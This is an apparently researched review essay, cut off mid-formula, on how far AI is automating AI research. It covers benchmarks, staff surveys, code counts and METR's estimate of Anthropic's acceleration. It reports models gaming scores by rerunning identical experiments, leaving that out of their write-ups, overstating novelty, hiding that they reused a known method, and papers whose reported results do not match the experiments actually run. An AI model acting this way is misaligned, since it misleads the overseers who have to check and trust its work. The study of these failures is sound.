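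Models are also learning to predict experimental results, which saves compute because researchers can skip experiments whose outcomes are obvious. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best forecasts closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows.

The Researcher had a reliable score to consult in these tests, which real research often lacks. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule and the data behind it, telling the Researcher only that a hidden score existed. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, taking it from slightly more efficient than the best expert to about half as efficient. The multiplier of Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the models might compare better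 if the experts had also worked under these conditions.

### Choosing what to work on

TasteVal gives every Researcher a problem, so it doesn't test whether they can choose problems worth working on, which is another part of research taste. AI looks much weaker at choosing problems. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5 chose correctly in 60% of the 92 pairs, and no other model did measurably better than chance. Other researchers agreed with the recorded preference an estimated 77% of the time.

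The human figure partly reflects how the preferences were selected. At first the ten researchers who supplied them agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores, then kept only preferences held with strong confidence, which raised agreement to 68%. Keeping only pairs of proposals with a wide gap between their scores raised it further. The benchmark thus covers the cases where people agree most. Even in those cases, nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have led to better research, so an AI with excellent but unusual taste would score badly.

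Some of the models' errors look more like systematic biases than poor research judgment. Swapping the order of the two proposals shifted the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

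There is also no clear trend over time. The models came out between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, and Claude Opus 5.0, one of the newest, did no better than chance. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's 60% is barely distinguishable from luck. But rapid progress like that on TasteVal would probably show up despite this noise.

It is less clear which part of taste is missing. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature up to 2025 in four fields, then compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what those fields published in 2026. The models matched human researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found nearly the reverse in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political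 scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. The results may differ because the two studies judged quality differently. *IdeaTaste* measured agreement with the next year's papers, which favors ideas that other people were about to have, while a better study might use an approach that nobody in the field was planning.

### Whole projects with a score to aim at

The most impressive result so far comes from a project published in April 2026, in which Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In these experiments, the strong model learns from the weak model's answers, many of which are wrong. The floor is the weak model's own accuracy, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling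 in about a week, while the agents closed 97%. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the strong model's accuracy would be 64.6% with the humans' methods and 79.4% with the agents'.

The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. Two people working a normal week would put in about 80 hours, so part of the difference comes from the extra hours, although at around $22 each those hours are cheap. The more serious caveats are that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Some of what the agents found may have worked only on the small models used in their experiments.

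Results transferred better in a study from August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and repeated the cycle, guided by public benchmarks. The best methods reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents had not used and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve the results.

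*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, a harder test from Epoch AI that asks an AI to make a discovery comparable to one that human researchers have recently published. In this case, the published discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to develop a new training technique. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

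Fable 5's method gave no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's gave a small one, equal on a generous reading to 35% of the gain from SDPO, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, and counted only the parts of the method that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15%. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, GPT-5.6 Sol's method would score 51.5. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that the model had access to.

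When Fable 5 and Sol struggled to make progress, both reran almost identical training runs and benefited from the random differences. If scores vary at random, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a method that does nothing can appear to work. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both models also presented their methods as more novel than they were. An automated researcher that misreports its work in these ways saves much less human time than it appears to, because somebody has to check every result.

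By the time Epoch finished, newer models were available whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Testing them could no longer reveal whether AI would have discovered the method, but it could reveal whether AI can implement an idea it already knows. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. Its account never mentioned the method, although it had searched the provided code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these attempts did as well as the original, which suggests that implementing the idea was also difficult.

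InnovationEval has used only one paper so far, and the models might have done better with a different one. Owen and Bye still conclude that AI is far from automating AI R&D, though they note that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

### Whole projects without a clear score

Much research begins with a question and no agreed measure of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. They gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute, then had the papers' authors review the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions. According to R&D World, the reviewers gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1,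 and one reviewer called the choice of experiments "bizarre".

The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the expert reviewers, then dropped them after quick tests on poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. When they asked other AIs to review their drafts, the reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents added caveats rather than doing better experiments. Both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

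A second model, run in different software, failed in the same ways, so a fault in one system is a less likely explanation. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. People who have spent months on a question may also prefer their own way of answering it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and also that some of the team are well known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself. They recruited co-authors with other views, who still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on an early idea.

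Studies that cover more papers review each one less thoroughly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 117 papers on 13 computer science topics for about $9 each. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10 and human submissions to a leading conference 5.42. These scores are weak evidence that Claude Code is competitive with human researchers, because the reviewer could barely tell good papers from bad ones. Its scores for accepted conference papers were only 0.25 points higher than for rejected ones, while human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52 points.

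Scores fell once reviewers could inspect the code and logs. Zhang and colleagues then checked all 117 papers by hand and judged that none was good enough for a leading conference. The reported results did not match the actual experimental results in 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code. Codex's papers had the fewest mismatches partly because its studies were the least ambitious, and many were too small to show much. The differences between the systems suggest that AI research need not involve fabrication, but also that a company could not safely accept such papers without reading them.

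The AI Scientist, an earlier system, was the first to carry out the whole research process, from having ideas to running experiments and writing them up, in three areas of machine learning. Its second version wrote the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review, at a workshop. Workshops generally accept more preliminary work than the conferences that host them, and Zhang and colleagues treat the acceptance as proof that AI can complete a paper rather than evidence that its papers are good.

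In November, *FrontierML* (Radar Digital) reported on a test in which five models had 12 hours for each of 25 machine-learning research challenges and had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five fell below the target. Models come closer to succeeding on less demanding work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, including planning research projects. The top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two-thirds of the criteria.

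### Why the results diverge

AI thoroughly outperforms researchers in some of these studies and fails badly in others published within months of them. Much of this difference comes from the standard the AI had to match.

| Test | Human work to match | Outcome for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | One researcher, four to eight hours | Far ahead |
| Alignment failures | 28 researchers, up to eight hours each | Best methods ahead |
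| TasteVal | Best expert attempt, 40 hours of chip time | Best model ahead |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Two researchers, about a week | Far ahead |
| InnovationEval | A published method | 15% of the gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Two papers that took months | Both rejected |
| ResearchArena, the test by Zhang and colleagues | Papers fit for a leading conference | None of 117 |

AI outperformed people who had hours or days to work, but it fell short when it had to match finished research. Published methods are also selected for success, because failed ideas rarely become papers. Two researchers given a week on InnovationEval's task might not have discovered SDPO either. But an AI company depends on the ideas that succeed, however many failures come first, so finished research is the more relevant standard for full automation.

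The tests that AI won also had clear scores, which agents could consult repeatedly. The experiment with hidden scoring in TasteVal suggests that such scores help, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because InnovationEval also had a clear score and the agents responded partly by exploiting its randomness. Scores are therefore most trustworthy when somebody has checked how the AI obtained them. Jaffe and Sherburn audited every run and found no cheating in the final submissions of the leading models, which they attribute partly to careful instructions and task design.

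Contamination, where a model has already seen the answers in training, makes it hard to repeat a test on newer models. SDPO was a fair test for Fable 5, but contamination made it useless for testing discovery by Fable 5.1. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret to prevent this, so outsiders cannot inspect them. Unpublished papers also avoid contamination, but only until they are published, and each one requires authors willing to spend time reviewing an AI's attempt.

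More realistic tests use more computing time, which makes them expensive to repeat. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for a chip, 40 chip-hours cost $100, which lets them run every model six times on each task. One attempt at InnovationEval's 3,000 chip-hours would cost $7,500. OpenRSI, a project that is planning tests closer to the scale of real model development, lists examples that need around 20,000 chip-hours, or roughly $50,000 per run. The most realistic tests will therefore tend to be run the fewest times, so luck will affect their results more.

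Finally, the models keep changing. Zhang and colleagues tested Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. If the trends in TasteVal continued and applied to writing papers, December's best models would use compute about ten times as efficiently, but their finished work would be only about 1.6 times as good. Judged by the first figure, a study from May would be obsolete, but most of its conclusions would still hold if the second is the better guide. TasteVal's hidden-score runs can't be used to settle which is better, because they covered only two models, both older than Opus 5.5.

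## How much AI speeds up the companies that build it

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as much code per day to its codebase as they had in 2024. In March, its researchers estimated that AI had increased their output about fourfold. By October, its models were improving roughly twice as fast as before. All three figures could be right, because the first is for code, the second for researchers' output and the third for progress in AI.

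The most important distinction is between labour uplift and acceleration of progress. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they produce with it. Acceleration of progress is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in some earlier period. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so a given labour uplift produces a smaller acceleration. Counts of code and surveys of staff are attempts to measure labour uplift, while benchmark scores can show acceleration.

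Most of the public figures come from Anthropic, and other companies may have gained more or less.

### Counting code

Anthropic says that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025. The amount of code each engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) puts it at 2.5 times that level in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

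Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. One reason is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a 2025 METR trial, ten programmers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI as when they couldn't.

Another reason is that people write more code of little value when AI makes code quick to write. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to build a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for the sake of one check. Even useful code can save less labour than it appears to. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic would probably never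 have had someone spend four years on that job, so the fixes reduced errors without saving four years of an engineer's time.

Claude's share of the code is an even weaker guide to how much AI speeds up engineers. In October 2025 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would still be less than twice as productive, again because much of the extra code would have very low value. The share also can't rise above 100%, so it will soon stop changing even if AI keeps making engineers faster.

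### From code to research

Kwa tried to work out what labour uplift an eightfold increase in code implies. His simplest model, known to economists as Cobb-Douglas, treats research output as

*Y* = *C*^β × *N*^(1−β)

where *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of everything else researchers produce, such as plans and analysis, and β is the share of their time that went on coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half and assumes that AI helps only with coding. Output then rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times.

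The obvious objection is that code may not be what research is short of. If good ideas are scarce, eight times as much code might hardly help. Kwa therefore varied how easily code can substitute for other work, which economists measure with a number called the elasticity of substitution. The uplift barely changed:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
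|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code is a poor substitute) | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (the simplest model) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 (code is a good substitute) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The estimates agree because researchers can shift time between coding and other work. When code is a poor substitute for other work, they cut their coding from half of their time to about a sixth. To produce eight times as much code in a third of the hours, they must be coding about 23 times as fast. Most of the benefit comes from the extra time for other work, which rises from 50% to 83% of their total. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller coding speedup explains the eightfold increase. The close agreement is partly a coincidence, since the estimates are least sensitive to the elasticity when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4.

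In the extreme case, where research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most double. Researchers already spent half their time on the other work, so even if coding took no time, they could do only twice as much other work and would have no use for more than twice as much code. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, which Kwa takes as evidence that the extra code is worth something. This inference holds only if researchers divide their time to get the most research done. If they write a lot of code because it has become fun, part of the increase is waste.

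Kwa's more cautious versions give lower figures. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, the uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI code also takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a rough central estimate from the 2025 trial, the uplift falls to about 2. Less favourable assumptions would lower it further. For example, if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains after removing the excess is worthless, useful code has risen only 2.7 times and the simplest model gives an uplift of 1.6.

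If AI also makes researchers 1.3 times as fast at everything besides coding, the simplest model's figure rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 from coding agents alone, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

### What employees report

Employees can take account of everything AI does for them, including help that doesn't show up in the codebase. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Counting only those projects should exclude most of the low-value work that people take on just because AI is available. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible.

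Taken literally, the claim that Mythos made Anthropic's technical employees four times more productive is very strong. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including time spent thinking and in meetings as well as coding. According to the post, a gain of that size is very unlikely.

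Respondents may instead have had something like speed in mind. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey with separate questions about the speed and the value of people's work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Someone who builds three tools in the time one used to take is three times as fast, but if two of the tools are rarely used, the work may be worth only a little more. Respondents estimated the change in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. METR had tentative reasons to think even these answers were too high.

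People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In METR's trial between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes this partly to inexperience with the tools, and the models were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown itself has little bearing on Anthropic in 2026. The size of the misjudgement is more relevant, because the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.4, and the same error would reduce Anthropic's 4x to about 2.8x. Nobody knows whether people who use AI all day make larger or smaller errors.

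METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but could not get a reliable answer from it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They probably gained a lot from it, so their absence made AI look less useful than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up, and it could not accurately time developers who had several agents working at once. Randomised trials are the best way to measure how much AI speeds up work, but they become harder to run as people depend more on AI.

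Anthropic has used staff surveys in its risk assessments too. In February 2026 it cited one as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. The March poll asked a different question, but its respondents also had to imagine how they would have worked without AI.

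In October the self-reported figure was about 12x, based on informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees voted with emoji on how much faster the most capable internal model made them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The figure is an average, so a few very high votes could have raised it a lot, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to vote. The apparent tripling since March is unreliable because Anthropic asked a more careful question then and reported the median.

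### Grading the work task by task

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company built it. Anthropic sampled its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models. It arranged these in a tree with 542 nodes, from broad areas of work down to 378 narrow types of task. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude graded the work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5.

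In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading corresponds to AL4, so people still supervised this work. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

A rise this steep could happen without an equally sudden change in what Claude can do, because a task counts toward the 26% only once it reaches AL4, however much AI was already contributing. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, modest improvements could have moved them all past it within months. The remaining tasks may be further from AL4.

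The index is also hard to convert into speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. But AI also helps with most of the other 74%, and the grades don't measure how much time that saves. A comment on Redwood Research's blog objects more broadly that the fraction of work done by AI is a nearly useless measure, because AI changes what work a company does. If a team of researchers carried on as before while agents ran thousands of additional minor tests, AI's share of the work would rise steeply, but the research might be hardly any faster.

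Another weakness is that Claude grades work done by Claude, so it may miss the same kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Documents and chat messages may also leave out much of the thinking and conversation in which people decide what to do, which would make the human share look too small. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations monitor measures like these, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

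OpenAI's figures on its automated research intern, also from September, don't measure how much time the agents saved either. They count the tasks in which a person intervened, so a one-line correction would count the same as an afternoon spent fixing an agent's work.

### Whether the models are improving faster

A company could produce more code and hand more of its work to AI without its models improving any faster, so METR examined the models themselves in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount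 and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

METR's access was limited. It saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but according to Brinsa, it neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

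METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Scores have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflects only uncertainty in each model's score. An index like the AECI has no natural unit, so comparing ten-point gains on easy and hard tests requires an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone are compatible with almost no acceleration.

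When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons: the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Most of the METR team nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Their judgement also drew on other internal evidence, most of which is not public.

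### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If models improve 1.9 times as fast as before, AI contributes about 0.7 of the additional 0.9. On this rough accounting, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, and other factors alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, does not account for Anthropic's acceleration. It is less sure about other causes, and thinks they probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the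 speedup came from AI.

New training methods can also speed up progress without help from AI labour. The best score on Epoch AI's public capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. That change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Claude wrote very little of Anthropic's code at the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. This earlier speedup cannot explain METR's result, because METR's comparison period begins at about the same time and so already includes the faster rate. But it shows that a change of method can double the rate of progress, and another such change since then may have contributed to METR's result.

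One unusually good model might also have made the rate look higher than it is. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above its predecessors in the spring of 2026. If progress jumped once and then continued at the old pace, a line drawn through the last year's scores would still look steeper for a while. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support this explanation. He argues that it no longer holds once the unreleased models are included, and that the estimate then rises from about 1.7 to 1.9.

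dprkay (2026), a reader who replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos combined with a trend about 1.6 times as steep as the earlier one. Scores over the coming months should help separate these possibilities, because a single jump affects the average rate less as more models come out.

The measurements also have problems. Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly before October 2025, and if so, a return to the normal pace would look like acceleration. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks now distinguish poorly between models because the models score so highly on them. The benchmarks also mostly use questions with clear answers, and agents have done much worse on research questions without a clear score. A doubled rate of improvement on the AECI therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models are improving twice as fast at the open-ended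 parts of research.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. That is a plausible commercial reason, and also a plausible safety reason for anyone worried about a race between AI companies. But the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the 80% figure, and METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

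Mowshowitz takes METR to imply that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. METR notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions, which gives it an incentive to be polite about them.

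According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders have little basis for judging this claim because Anthropic removed the details of bottlenecks, among other details.

### Anthropic's own threshold

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters more than it should, because Anthropic has made a doubling part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July, under which AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if two conditions hold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI's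 automation of research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's statements have moved steadily towards that threshold. In April 2026 it described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". By early November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

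METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early warning threshold by 15 July. METR agrees, however, that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

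METR's comparison differs slightly from the one in the policy. AI was already giving some help by 2025, so METR's earlier period may include a little AI-driven progress, which would make the later acceleration look too small. The policy also refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered, while METR used a nineteen-month average that may include a slow stretch, which would make the acceleration look too large. Neither correction is likely to be as large as the range of estimates that METR would not find surprising, which runs from 1.3 to 3. The uncertainty is so wide that Anthropic could cross its threshold months before anyone could show that it had.

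## Why faster researchers do not mean equally fast progress

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than a factor of two. In November 2026 Cotra estimated this speedup at about 10x, based on METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. She warned that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

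### From capabilities to algorithms

Suppose effective compute doubles three times a year, twice because of better algorithms and once because of more training compute. Doubling the pace of progress would require six doublings a year. If training compute still contributes only one, algorithms have to contribute five, which is 2.5 times as many as before.

If algorithms account for a share *s* of progress, they have to improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast for the overall pace to double. Redwood Research puts the share at about two-thirds, which gives the 2.5 in this example, while a share of one-half gives 3. Cotra thought 2.5 to 3 was reasonable but used a wider range of 2 to 3, because it is uncertain how much Anthropic has sped up and how much of that speedup AI caused.

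This step assumes that training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, which may not last. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. If Anthropic and OpenAI together have 20% of the world's AI compute and both keep outgrowing the world's stock at that pace, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can hardly grow faster than the world's stock. If training compute in the example contributed only half a doubling a year, algorithms would have to improve 2.75 times as fast.

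### From algorithms to researchers

Finding better algorithms takes compute as well as people. According to Denain and Wu at Epoch AI, before the training run that produces a named model, companies use compute to run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release.

Cotra treats labour and experiment compute as about equally important and combines them with the Cobb-Douglas formula, which Kwa also used to estimate the value of extra code. The speed of algorithmic progress is then

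*L*^0.5 × *E*^0.5

where *L* is the labour uplift and *E* is experiment compute relative to its usual trend. If *E* stays at 1, making researchers four times as fast doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, and making them nine times as fast triples it. The labour uplift has to be the square of the speedup, so Cotra's range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.

That range applies only when progress first speeds up. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Before AI helped much, hiring and new chips made up for this and kept progress steady. When progress speeds up, research gets harder sooner, but the company still hires people at the old rate.

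For example, suppose each year's worth of progress at the old pace makes research twice as hard, and new staff and chips normally double the research effort every year to keep up. If algorithms start improving 2.5 times as fast, four months bring ten months' worth of progress. Research is then 1.78 times as hard, but new staff and chips have raised the effort only 1.26 times. Holding the new pace would take a further 1.41 times as much effort, which means doubling the labour uplift from 6.25x at the start to 12.5x after four months. Anthropic's progress had been fast for several months by November, so Cotra raised her estimate to about 10x.

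She notes that this is close to the 12x in Anthropic's informal staff polls. The match is weak evidence, because the polls were so loose and her assumptions would also fit a figure well below or above 10x.

A 10x uplift also increases output more than hiring ten times as many staff, because a team of ten gets less done than one person working ten times as fast. Cotra therefore doubts that Anthropic could have sped up this much through hiring, no matter how many people it added.

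A small speedup in engineering becomes a much smaller speedup in overall progress, because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to algorithms, and algorithms are only one source of progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI was making engineers at a leading company 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

### How much depends on the weights

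Equal weights are a guess. Redwood Research gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, but considers weights for labour as high as 0.7 or as low as 0.3 somewhat plausible. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate the weights from spending, because in a competitive market compute's weight should equal its share of research spending. They guess that share is between 59% and 75%, which leaves labour with a weight of about one-third. The table applies each weight to the same goal of doubling overall progress while compute grows as usual.

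| Weight on labour | Uplift needed if algorithms supply two-thirds of progress | Uplift needed if they supply half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7x | 4.8x |
| 0.55 (Redwood Research) | 5.3x | 7.4x |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 6.3x | 9x |
| 0.33 (Ho and Whitfill) | 16x | 27x |
| 0.3 | 21x | 39x |

So doubling progress could require an uplift of anywhere from about 4x to about 40x, before any adjustment for ideas getting harder to find. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing. Its staff reported 4x at the time, which puts the estimate at the top of the range. Redwood Research thought a true uplift of 40x would do far more than double progress, and understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8x. Anthropic had not published its method, but a low weight on labour would give 40x, as in the last row of the table.

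Better spending data would narrow the range, but outsiders have little of it. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, for example, cannot separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

Cotra's calculation also assumes that experiment compute stayed on its usual trend. With equal weights, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast requires *L* × *E* to equal 6.25. If Anthropic had also doubled its experiment compute relative to trend, a labour uplift of 3.1x would have been enough. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to increase experiment compute too, because each input limits how useful the other is. He calculates that if Anthropic increased it in proportion to the labour uplift, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half. AI could still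 be given some credit for the extra chips, since the company would have had less use for them otherwise.

### If labour cannot replace compute

Cobb-Douglas makes a strong assumption, which is that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. A more general formula, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), drops it. With equal weights, the speed of algorithmic progress is

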